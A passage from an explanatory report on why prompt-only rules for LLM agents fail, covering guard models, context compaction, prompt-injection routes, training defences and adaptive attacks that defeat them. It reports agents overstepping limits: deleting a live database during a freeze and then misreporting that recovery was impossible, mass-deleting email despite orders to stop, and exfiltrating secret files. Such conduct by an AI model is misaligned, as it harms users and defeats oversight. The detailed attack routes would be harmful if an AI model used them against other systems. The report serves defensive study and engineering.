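Without the rules in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 ran a violating call in 98.5 percent of in-domain and 99.3 percent of out-of-domain threat episodes. These rates are high mostly because the researchers built the threat episodes from violations that Sonnet 5 had committed without the rules. With the rules in its prompt, the rates fell to 14.8 and 13.2 percent, and the agent refused about 9 percent of legitimate requests.

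The researchers also tested separate judge models, which they call guards. A guard receives the user's request, the proposed call, the rules, the tool's description and some information about the current state, then decides whether to allow the call. The table gives the percentage of threat episodes in which a violation got through and the percentage of legitimate episodes that the system wrongly blocked or refused.

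| Evaluator | Violations, in-domain | Wrong blocks, in-domain | Violations, out-of-domain | Wrong blocks, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 itself, with the rules | 14.8 | 8.8 | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 32.5 | 2.8 | 28.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-6-luna | 16.6 | 15.1 | 13.8 | 19.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 6.6 |
| Clef-Flash | 13.5 | 12.2 | 10.5 | 13.2 |
| Phi-4 | 15.0 | 28.4 | 17.1 | 31.6 |
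| Qwen3-14B, asked for a verdict only | 24.5 | 10.7 | 27.0 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, asked for evidence, then a verdict in a second call | 16.1 | 7.7 | 19.1 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, asked for both in one reply | 19.6 | 3.6 | 17.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 8.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained with a fixed set of attack strategies | 10.8 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on labels from a program | 11.4 | 6.5 | 11.2 | 2.6 |
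| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 33.1 | 2.8 | 39.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 21.1 | 10.3 | 20.4 | 9.9 |

Having a second model enforce the rules did not reliably help. PolicyGuard-4B, a small model built for this job, missed about twice as many violations as Sonnet 5 did on its own, and Phi-4 blocked more than a quarter of legitimate episodes. The best guard was trained for ten rounds against an attacking model that generated new requests using a growing collection of strategies that had worked before. This guard reduced violations by 40 to 44 percent compared with Sonnet 5 applying the rules itself, but still let through about one in twelve.

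Much of the gain from training came from making the guard block calls it already suspected. The guards based on Qwen3 could either block a call or ask for it to be verified, but only a block stopped the call. When Shang and colleagues rescored the results as if every flagged call had been blocked, the untrained Qwen3-14B missed 3.2 percent of in-domain violations and the trained one 3.0 percent. Under this scoring, the trained guard also stopped 12.5 percent of legitimate in-domain episodes and 17.8 percent of other legitimate episodes. Training did less for precision outside the researchers' own environments. In a pilot with simulated tools, it reduced missed violations from 20 to 2.2 percent but raised wrong blocks by about 13 percentage points.

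The fourth question of the inventory also applies to these guards. If a guard's reply was unreadable, the test software let the call run. This rarely mattered here, since Haiku 4.5 produced only two such replies, but a builder who copied this design would have a safeguard that fails open whenever someone can make it produce an unreadable reply.

Nearly all of these errors concern rules that code could have applied. The researchers kept a test case only if their own program could give a definite verdict on it, and they say developers can use such programs directly where complete ones exist. They did not include the program in the comparison. They trained a guard because many organisations write rules in ordinary language and never turn them into code, the situation Baracaldo describes. The rules are synthetic, and each violation is visible in a single call, so the test omits violations that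 appear only across several steps.

A model may break rules even when nobody wants it to. Baracaldo cites *Agent Meltdowns*, a 2026 study by Jha and colleagues that exposed agents to ordinary errors such as a missing file. Agents took dangerous actions in 64.7 percent of the runs where they encountered an error, including attempts to get around access controls. In more than half of those cases, the agent never told the user.

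### A code freeze without a lock

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose software builds applications from users' descriptions. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing without approval. No attacker was involved, but the agent still deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

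Lemkin's account comes from social media posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The cause is less certain. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked and ignored explicit instructions, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database, a claim that was easier to check and proved wrong when he recovered the data himself.

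The inventory can be made without explaining the model's behaviour. The freeze was an instruction that the agent's model had to evaluate, and when the model got it wrong, the agent still had access to the live database. Baracaldo uses the incident as the main example of Pretty Please enforcement, since database access control has long been a form of hard enforcement. Masad's remedy follows the same reasoning. In a post that NDTV reproduced, he announced an automatic separation between development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". With that separation, a model that misreads a freeze during development can damage only the development copy. Replit also began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code.

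### Rules that drop out of the context

A model can also break a rule because the rule is no longer in its context. This can happen through *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a summary. The summary is usually mostly about the task, so it may leave out an instruction given an hour earlier about what not to do.

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported such a case in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw to her email, asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction, according to a post by Yue that Willison reproduced. The agent began deleting email in bulk. Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and she had to run to the computer that hosted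 it.

The explanation is Yue's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her without independently confirming it. OpenClaw has an approval step in code for commands on the user's computer, but its documentation says the step is off by default for a trusted single user. If Yue kept that default, her sentence in the chat was the only safeguard against the model's deletions.

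Controlled tests show that compaction can have this effect. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a rule, had them work through a long series of harmless tasks, and then made a request that the rule forbade. A program checked each tool call for the forbidden effect. Chen used nine rules and seven models, with 27 runs per model in each condition. While the rule was in the context, no model broke it. After a single compaction, they broke it in 30 percent of runs. The rate varied widely by model. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule, Gemini-3.5-flash did so in 4 percent of runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 did so in 59 percent.

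Chen's test was easier, which probably explains most of the gap between the perfect score before compaction and the 13 to 15 percent that Shang and colleagues measured. Chen's requests were plain, such as an email to an outside address, whereas Shang and colleagues had a model compose requests that would lead to violations.

Chen also tested whether losing the rule caused the failures. GLM-5.1 followed the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, so length alone did not explain them. When Chen gave it a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60 percent of the time, and when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the violations stopped. When Chen swapped the models' summaries, GLM-5.1 broke rules in 53 percent of runs with DeepSeek's summaries, compared with 7 percent with its own, which suggests its good record came from how it summarised.

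Rules specific to an organisation were most at risk. Across the seven models, violations of rules such as a spending limit rose from 0 to 50 percent after compaction. Violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 percentage points, because models often follow these norms without being told to. A builder who tests an agent only on obviously dangerous requests could therefore miss the problem. All three of the accounts assistant's original rules are the firm's own, although a model might refuse to share client data even without rule 3.

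The location of a rule also made a large difference. Chen tested three models with five organisational rules, placing the same rule in different parts of the context before compaction.

| Where the rule was | Rise in violations after compaction, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 |
| User's instruction | 50 |
| Memory entry | 45 |
| Tool output | 33 |

The system message was safe because the software kept it out of the summary. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, since Chen forced the summaries to be very short. When the word limit fell from 300 to 15, violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. But Chen also found the problem in software that developers already use. With a summarising component from LangMem, a memory toolkit for agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule in 95 percent of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70 percent.

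How Claude Code treats a rule also depends on where the rule is written. According to Anthropic's documentation, the instruction file in a project's top folder persists through compaction, while rules tied to particular files or subfolders are summarized with the rest of the conversation. If a user types "don't push until I review", the judge model in auto mode will block matching actions, but compaction may remove the message. Anthropic therefore recommends an ask or deny rule for a lasting guarantee.

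The accounts assistant's written rules are all in its system prompt, which its builder can exempt from compaction, but the manager's chat instructions are not protected in this way. Suppose the manager writes on Monday that Oriel should get no money until they have spoken. If the assistant works through 200 emails before it reaches Oriel's invoice, compaction may have removed that instruction, so it needs its own row in the inventory. Chen's remedy copies such rules into a protected store and restores them word for word after each compaction, which reduced violations to zero when there was no attacker. This keeps the instruction available to the model, but withholding Oriel's payment still depends on the model applying it.

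## Why a constraint the model interprets fails open

The same model evaluates all five of the accounts assistant's rules and reads the suppliers' emails. Tests such as those by Shang and colleagues measure how often a model misapplies rules when nobody has planted text in its tools' results. They don't cover an attacker who can write to the inbox, choose text for its effect on the model's decision, and keep trying until something works.

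### What the verdict depends on

A *gate* is whatever decides if an action may run. It takes a rule $r$, a proposed action $a$ and a context $c$, and returns a verdict $v$:

$$v = G(r, a, c), \qquad v \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$$

For the accounts assistant, $r$ could be rule 1, $a$ a payment of 95 euros to Kestrel, and $c$ everything in the prompt. The assistant has no separate gate, so its model returns "allow" by requesting the payment and "deny" by doing something else.

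The context has two parts: $u$, which only the firm and the manager can write, and $x$, which outsiders can write. Because a language model samples its output, it allows a given action with some probability. If the rule forbids $a$, the figure that matters for security is the highest such probability over $X$, the set of all texts that an attacker could get into the context:

$$\max_{x \in X} \Pr[\,G(r, a, (u, x)) = \text{allow}\,]$$

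A builder who tests a thousand emails learns how often each of those emails succeeds. An attacker may write one that the builder didn't think of and that succeeds more often. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty: people expect a guardrail to preserve the authority of the intended instructions, even though the material a model processes can influence how the model processes it.

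A gate $G'(r, a, u)$ that never reads $x$ returns the same verdict for the same $r$, $a$ and $u$, whatever is in the inbox. An example is a program that looks up the recipient of each payment in the supplier list and denies the payment if the name is missing. An attacker can still influence $a$, because a deceived model may request the payment to Kestrel, but the lookup result doesn't depend on why the model requested it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a general rule of this kind, under which an agent may read and quote text that outsiders can write, but such text cannot by itself authorise a tool choice or establish that someone has given an approval.

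The attacker must also be unable to influence the rule, even when a program enforces it. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied Progent, a system in which a model reads the user's latest message and writes a list of permitted tool calls, which a program then enforces. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in Claude Code and Codex, a model-written summary replaced the user's latest message. In one of their banking examples, Progent blocked a transfer requested in a planted transaction record. The summary then listed the blocked transfer as unfinished work, so the next list of permissions allowed exactly one transfer, to the attacker, and the program enforced that list correctly.

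One proposed remedy attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives. After a compaction, the model that writes the permissions receives only the tagged messages, complete and in order. If any check fails, the list of permissions is empty and no tool call can run. An attacker can therefore block tool calls but cannot influence which ones are permitted.

A gate of this type is only as reliable as the rules and records people give it. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a design in which the organisation running the agent supplies the policy and the labels that record where data came from, rather than having the model infer them. The design cannot correct for a source that someone wrongly trusted. If a careless employee adds Kestrel to the supplier list, the lookup will allow the payment.

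### Telling a forged record from a genuine one

It might seem that a better model would solve the problem by recognising lies. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on this for any process that decides from text alone, without reliable information about who wrote which part. Suppose the process reads a record that contains a value, such as a notice with a supplier's new account number. Let $P_L$ be the distribution of everything the process reads when a legitimate source wrote the record, and $P_A$ the distribution when the attacker wrote it. Let $p_L$ and $p_A$ be the probabilities that the process then accepts the value. The theorem is:

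$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The bound holds because the chance of acceptance depends only on the text $t$, so it is some function $g(t)$ between 0 and 1. $p_L$ is the average of $g$ over legitimate cases and $p_A$ is its average over forged ones, and these averages cannot differ by more than TV.

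If that distance were 0.3 for notices of a new bank account, a model that accepted 95 percent of genuine notices would have to accept at least 65 percent of forged ones. If forged notices match genuine ones in format and in the kinds of values they contain, and nothing else in the context distinguishes them, the distance is zero and any model, however capable, accepts both at the same rate. The model could refuse every notice, but then it would also ignore suppliers who really had changed banks.

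The limit matters most when an attack resembles a legitimate message. Suppliers routinely announce new bank accounts but seldom give instructions to a customer's software, so a model can learn to notice such instructions. Fei and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 summarise sessions that contained a planted instruction. Of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account number or other identifier, 219 marked it as suspicious. When the attacker wrote the account number as ordinary data, with no instruction, most summaries left it unmarked.

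### Five routes to a wrong verdict

An attacker can mislead the accounts assistant's model about its rules in at least five ways, which leave different traces in the log of the assistant's context, thoughts and tool calls.

One way to get around such a constraint is to claim an authority or an exception. Someone writing as Oriel Print asks for the client contact list and adds that the firm's auditors have exempted the request from the usual restrictions. Rule 3 has no exception for auditors, but company rules often have unwritten exceptions, so the model may accept this one. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 email in which the attacker claimed that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to process employee profiles. Outside researchers reported the attack, which worked on ChatGPT half the time in tests with one particular user request.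 OpenAI compares spotting such an email to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

Attackers can also fake the context that the model relies on. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) records an attack in which one planted step led to a web page with an invented policy, meant to make an earlier planted step look official. The defence in that test rejected the step, but a model that checked the earlier step against the policy would have been comparing two texts by the same attacker.

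After an attack by this route, the accounts assistant's log would show a successfully sent email containing the contact list, and perhaps a thought that mentions the auditors. A reviewer can expose the attack by finding where the exemption first entered the context. It came from the inbox, and neither the system prompt nor the manager mentioned it.

An attacker can also redefine a term. Rule 3 depends on the words "client data", which the firm has never defined. The attacker might write in an email that names and phone numbers are ordinary business information, and that "client data" means financial records. The model can then apply rule 3 faithfully and still send the contact list. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tactic in an airline test, where a simulated customer wants to cancel an accidental booking. The airline's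 rules don't accept an accident as a reason to cancel, so the customer calls it a change of plans.

The log of a redefinition can look reassuring, since the model's thought may quote rule 3 and conclude that the email complies. Even a correct thought doesn't guarantee a safe action. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested a defence that inserts a warning into the model's reasoning when a detector finds signs of an injection. In 108 of 4,260 runs, the model received the warning and the attack still succeeded. In a recurring pattern among these failures, the model correctly wrote that the tool's content was untrusted, then made the harmful call anyway. The paper calls such reasoning "advisory rather than binding". Reviewers therefore need to check the tool calls themselves against the rules, since the model's thoughts may not match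 its calls.

A false claim that the manager has already approved Oriel's invoice by phone, for example, can make a rule seem satisfied without changing its wording. The log would then contain a payment above 1,000 euros that the agent made without first asking the manager, and the only record of an approval would be in an email.

Fei and colleagues tested a related case in which the model also had the correct fact. The user gave the assistant the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which stated a different account number as plain data. After the context was compacted into a summary, the user asked the assistant to pay the rent. Permissions written from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, and still in 59 percent of cases when GPT-5.5 wrote them. Permissions written from the user's own words never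 allowed it. An agent running on GPT-5.4-mini, acting on the summary and the permissions written from it, completed the transfer to the attacker's account in 33 of 80 episodes.

The theorem did not make these errors inevitable, because the user had already said whom to pay. The summary put both numbers side by side, and the model that wrote the permissions could no longer reliably distinguish the user's number from the other one. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) calls the general pattern "trust inheritance", in which one stage of a system accepts an earlier stage's output without checking it.

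An attacker can split a forbidden act into permitted steps without lying about the rules. Suppose Oriel's email presents its 1,850 euros as two instalments of 925 euros. Neither payment is above 1,000 euros, so the model can make both without asking the manager. The log contains two payments that each comply with rule 2, and a reviewer has to add them up to see the problem.

This route also works against a program that checks one call at a time. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, an email based on a public document may be harmless, while one that depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file may be a leak, yet the request to send either can look the same. A gate meant to stop split payments therefore needs a record of earlier payments. An attacker can still affect that record by influencing which payments the agent requests. But if ordinary code records each payment as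 it happens, the record is accurate, and a claim in an email cannot change it.

The last route removes the rule from the context. Chen calls the deliberate version a compaction-eviction attack. The attacker either sends enough material to force a compaction or plants an instruction to the model that writes the summary. With a fixed instruction, GLM-5.1 went from never breaking a rule to breaking one in 22 percent of runs. Averaged over the seven models, however, the violation rate was about the same with the instruction (28 percent of runs) as after an ordinary compaction (30 percent). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 19 percent to zero.

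Much of the danger exists without an attacker. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that on a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary lost about one rule on average, although the models were told to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73 of the three per compaction and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule stays lost. An attacker may only need to send long attachments and wait. Like Chen's models, the five models in *The Missing Boundary* (2026) lost control after compaction only when the summary omitted the limits on what they could do.

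If compaction removed the manager's Monday order to hold Oriel's payment, the log would show an ordinary payment to a listed supplier and no reasoning about the order. To find the cause, a reviewer would need a copy of the context from before the compaction.

### Why the error runs towards permission

Models make mistakes in both directions. An attacker could also use planted text to stop a legitimate payment, for example by accusing Brandt Paper of fraud, which would be a nuisance for Brandt and the firm. But when the rule forbids an action the attacker wants, several features of the design lead a deceived model to allow the action.

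The payment tool is already enabled, so a forbidden payment goes out unless the model recalls the rule, recognises that it applies, and does not take the next step the task seems to require. An attacker needs to disrupt only one of these three. Summer Yue's orders to her OpenClaw agent to stop had the same weakness, because they gave the model more text to interpret but did not disable its tools.

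Security engineers generally prefer to deny everything by default and list what is permitted. If they leave something legitimate off that list, it is blocked and someone soon complains, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions lets something through and nobody may notice. Rule 1 of the accounts assistant is worded as a list of permitted suppliers, but it works like a prohibition because the payment tool accepts any recipient. Brandt will phone the firm if the assistant wrongly withholds its 420 euros, but Kestrel has no reason to report money it should not have received. A builder who adjusts the prompt in response to complaints will therefore tend to make the assistant more permissive.

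A deceived model also raises no error. When a model's provider has an outage or a reply is unreadable, the surrounding software can detect that it has no verdict, and the builder can set it to deny the action, just as Fei and colleagues' gate grants no permissions when a check fails. A deceived model produces a valid tool call with plausible arguments, so a setting that denies on error is not triggered. The assistant may then tell the manager that it paid Oriel "as approved", because the model treats the attacker's version of events as true.

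*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that systems deny by default when an instruction's origin is unclear. Software can follow this advice only if something other than the model tracks origins. If the model has to judge whether an email's origin is unclear, an attacker can try to make the origin look clear.

When a rule depends on the model's interpretation, the builder also loses a warning of attacks. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and their early attempts may show up in the log. If a checker blocks a payment to Kestrel, it records a denial. But if the model itself refuses to follow Kestrel's email, it makes no tool call, so the log contains no sign of the attempt. The builder would have to search the model's thoughts and replies for refusals, and the attacker could send further versions in the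 meantime.

### The FORGE case study

Palumbo and colleagues tested a rule that existed only in the prompt, as a baseline for FORGE, their system for enforcing rules in code. They gave an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini a tool for sending email and access to files at four security levels, from unclassified to top secret. Recipients also had clearance levels, and outsiders had the lowest. In the baseline agent's prompt, they told it not to exfiltrate data, which means sending confidential data to someone who should not have it.

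The user asked the agent to summarize a company's conflicts of interest. The file about that company contained a real answer, followed by a planted passage written like a system update. According to the passage, a compliance audit required the agent to send the firm's top-secret merger plans to an outside auditor. The agent sent them in all five attacked trials. In the harmless half of each trial, it correctly emailed a colleague a summary of a quarterly report.

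The passage combined several of the routes above. It claimed the authority of the company's executives, asserted an exemption from the normal email rules, and stated as fact that the head of information security had already approved the auditor's address. The prompt's rule remained in the context throughout, but a model that believed the passage could treat the email as an authorised disclosure that a rule against exfiltration did not cover. Nothing in the software would have stopped the agent, because it was able to list files, read them and send email. When FORGE enforced its policies in code, none of the attacks succeeded.

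Even if the five trials were independent, five successes would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 48 percent, using the usual 95 percent interval. All five also used the same planted passage against the same small model from 2025, at a low temperature (0.2) that makes its outputs more alike. The researchers attribute the failures to the model's acceptance of the audit story, but they didn't test a version of the file with the same demands and no story, so the experiment doesn't show how much the story contributed. The result shows that a plain prohibition in the prompt can fail completely against one plausible pretext, but it doesn't show how often current models would fail.

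### What interpretation can do

A checker cannot enforce a requirement missing from its policy, even when its developers have mathematically proved parts of the checker correct, as in *Agenra* (2026). A model may still notice when an action violates that requirement. Suppose a listed supplier sends a 600-euro invoice for printing a brochure that the firm cancelled last month. The payment complies with rules 1 and 2, so a simple program would make it. A model that has read about the cancellation in another email could query the payment.

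*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a more general reason for wanting interpretation. The same action may be legitimate or a violation depending on who authorised it, why, and in what circumstances. An email containing a client's address could be a leak or the delivery instruction a courier needs. A rule that checks only the tool and its arguments will often get one of these cases wrong.

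Models also have their own norms, which give the firm some protection against obvious harms it forgot to prohibit. When Chen ran the same requests with no rule in the context, the seven models still avoided the forbidden action in 53 percent of runs.

Even FORGE uses a language model for rules that code cannot express. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' case studies, a manager's agent asked a personal agent when a man named Alex was free. The personal agent's first answer mentioned his medical appointments and a dinner with his parents. A second model, prompted to check whether the text revealed reasons for his absence, flagged the answer, and the revised version gave only the times. The accounts assistant's rule about discretion would need a similar check. The researchers caution that a cleverly worded answer could get past this kind of check, and that its error rate under attack is unknown.

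According to *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), rules in a prompt also add almost no delay and are easy to read and change without retraining the model.

Some models ask before acting when they are unsure, which can prevent mistakes. This helps when the model has a doubt and the attacker cannot impersonate the person who answers. The accounts assistant's question tool meets the second condition if only the manager can reply through it. The first condition is harder to secure, because if the model accepts a false claim that the manager has already approved a payment, it has no reason to ask.

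Interpretation is safest where it can only add a refusal. Suppose a payment needs the approval of both the supplier lookup $G'$ and the model $M$. Then, for any text $x$,

$$\Pr[\text{both allow}] \le \Pr[\,G'(r, a, u) = \text{allow}\,]$$

If the lookup denies a payment to Kestrel, the right-hand side is zero and no email can get the payment through. The model may still catch a payment that the lookup wrongly allows, such as the one for the cancelled brochure, but its chance of doing so depends on what the attacker writes.

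Letting a model grant permission is riskier. In *Kairos* (2026), a written policy settles some cases and passes the others to a model, which judges them against the user's task. Because that model reads untrusted content, *Kairos* treats it as a target of injection and leaves it out of the part of the system that must be trustworthy. If the model refuses every case it receives, the system permits only what the policy allows. An attacker who deceives the model can gain approval only for actions the policy leaves to the model, but the policy doesn't limit how often such attacks succeed.

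The model's refusals do stop many attacks. OpenAI reports that attackers usually try to make ChatGPT pass secret information from a conversation to a third party, and that most of the attempts it knows about fail because the model refuses. For the rest, OpenAI uses a separate mechanism that detects the transmission and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. OpenAI gives no figures, and its account cannot include attacks it failed to detect. It also expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would. That may be right for most deceptions, but a forged notice that matches a genuine one would deceive any reader who had only the text.

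A model that resists known attacks can also fail when the attacker adapts. One model in Chen's tests never broke a rule under the fixed instruction to the summariser, but broke it in 65 percent of runs after Chen optimised the instruction.

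## Training the model to resist injected instructions

The accounts assistant's rules would hold more often if its model rarely followed instructions from outsiders. Developers try to achieve this by training the model further or by changing how outsiders' text appears in the prompt, but the rules still depend on the model's own interpretation.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that models were easy to hijack because they often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. The researchers proposed ranking system messages first, then the user's messages, then tool results. Under this ranking, a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones. Otherwise it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it has no other way to proceed.

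The researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo this ranking with two kinds of example. To teach it when to comply, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. To teach it when not to comply, they added a conflicting instruction and trained the model to give the answer it would have given without that instruction. For web browsing, a second model wrote the planted instructions and was rewarded when they confused the target model.

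The training improved resistance by up to 63 percent in the researchers' tests. The model also became better at ignoring instructions in results from tools the training had not covered. But it refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks, and the researchers thought powerful attacks would probably still work.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but OpenAI still trains models on the ranking, now with a developer rank between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it in terms of acceptable responses. Let $R$ be the set of responses that satisfy every instruction accepted so far, and $N$ the set that satisfy the next instruction down. The model then updates $R$ as follows:

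$$R_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} R \cap N & \text{if at least one response is in both sets} \\ R & \text{if none is} \end{cases}$$

Rule 3 permits only responses that keep client data inside the firm. No such response satisfies Oriel's request for the contact list, so the model should ignore the request. Under a literal reading of the formula, though, the model would follow any emailed instruction that higher-ranked instructions don't rule out, such as a request to copy an outside address into every reply. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by counting unrelated instructions as conflicts.

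Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Each exercise had a high-ranked instruction, a short program to grade the answer, and a blank for a lower-ranked message. An attacking model wrote that message, testing drafts on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revising them, so the attacks became harder to resist as GPT-5-Mini improved. The researchers kept the tasks easy so that a failure would usually mean GPT-5-Mini had followed the wrong instruction.

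Training raised average resistance over 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 percent, and resistance on OpenAI's internal set of planted instructions for agents from 44 to 100 percent. The researchers also paid people to attack the models and revise their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks with the original model and 11.7 percent with the trained one, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original. Their tasks were things like extracting a secret PIN, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks through emails to an agent. When the researchers trained another model to attack the finished one, the attacking model's success rate rose throughout its training.

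Other researchers have changed the number of ranks or the source of the examples. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and includes the severity of a violation in the training objective. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each to produce the right and wrong answers.

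A ranking helps only if the software labels each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement, because a trained model gives more influence to text with a high-ranked label. Cline's issue-sorting workflow inserted strangers' issue titles into the agent's prompt, so a model that followed the ranking perfectly could still have treated a title as part of Cline's own instructions. The accounts assistant's builder should pass emails to the model only as tool results, never in the system prompt.

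### Marking untrusted text

*Spotlighting*, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, requires no training. The software puts special markers around text from outsiders, and the prompt tells the model to treat whatever is between them as data. Patlan and colleagues' tags around web content worked this way. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that spotlighting marks where text came from but does not isolate it, since the model still reads everything in one context.

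*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested spotlighting on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks involving banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, spotlighting reduced the average success rate of five fixed attacks from 33.3 to 29.1 percent. When the planted text imitated the markers of the model's chat template, spotlighting made almost no difference (45.7 percent, compared with 46.2 without it). The agent also completed slightly fewer tasks with spotlighting when nobody attacked it. A larger model might make better use of spotlighting, but these results are weak for a method that many builders can add in an afternoon and then rely on.

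### A separate channel for data

StruQ, also from 2024, gives untrusted data its own type of message. The application passes the instruction and the data separately, and the software that assembles the prompt stops text in the data from ending the data section early. Researchers then fine-tune the model (train it further) on prompts with an instruction planted in the data, using the correct answer to the real instruction as the target. The design resembles a parameterised database query, but the model has only learned to treat the data section differently, and no rule enforces this.

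*SecAlign* (2024) also shows the model what a wrong answer looks like. Suppose the user asks for a recipe, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer $y_w$ is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer $y_l$ is about yoga. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the original. For the attacked prompt $x$, the ratio

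$$r(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

is above 1 if training has made answer $y$ more likely and below 1 if it has made $y$ less likely. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{r(y_l)}{r(y_w)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than the original to give the recipe and less likely to discuss yoga.

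The 2024 SecAlign paper reported little loss of usefulness, but this did not hold for agents. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Llama-3.3-70B, and the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks the model completed fell from 59.8 to 6.2 percent. SecAlign's training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction it read, whatever its source. In AgentDojo the last instruction was often the user's own request, and the agent returned an empty reply.

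Chen and colleagues placed about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data and used the model's own answers as training targets instead of an older model's. The Llama agent completed 84.5 percent of harmless tasks with both changes, but only 15.5 percent with one of them. The success rate of a standard fixed attack fell from 14.7 to 1.9 percent. Only Llama completed more tasks than its original version, but Qwen3.6-27B lost only about two percentage points of completed tasks while its attack success rate fell from 26.7 to 2.2 percent.

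### Attackers who adapt to the defence

These low rates came from fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who could revise their text. In each attack, the attacker repeatedly tried text on the defended model, scored the result, and used the scores to write a better version.

The team ran this loop in four ways. One method used the model's gradients to choose tokens that made the attack more likely to work. Another used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model. A third had a language model rewrite the most promising candidates over many generations. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, the team chose the method it thought most likely to succeed.

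| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Adds markers to separate instructions from data | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a defensive prompt found by an algorithm | 96 to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against examples of harmful requests | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to use a separate data channel | Every case tested |
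| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on preferred and rejected answers | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

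Original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero. In the same AgentDojo environment, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and Meta-SecAlign reported an attack success rate of 2 percent. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, so their results matter less for the accounts assistant.

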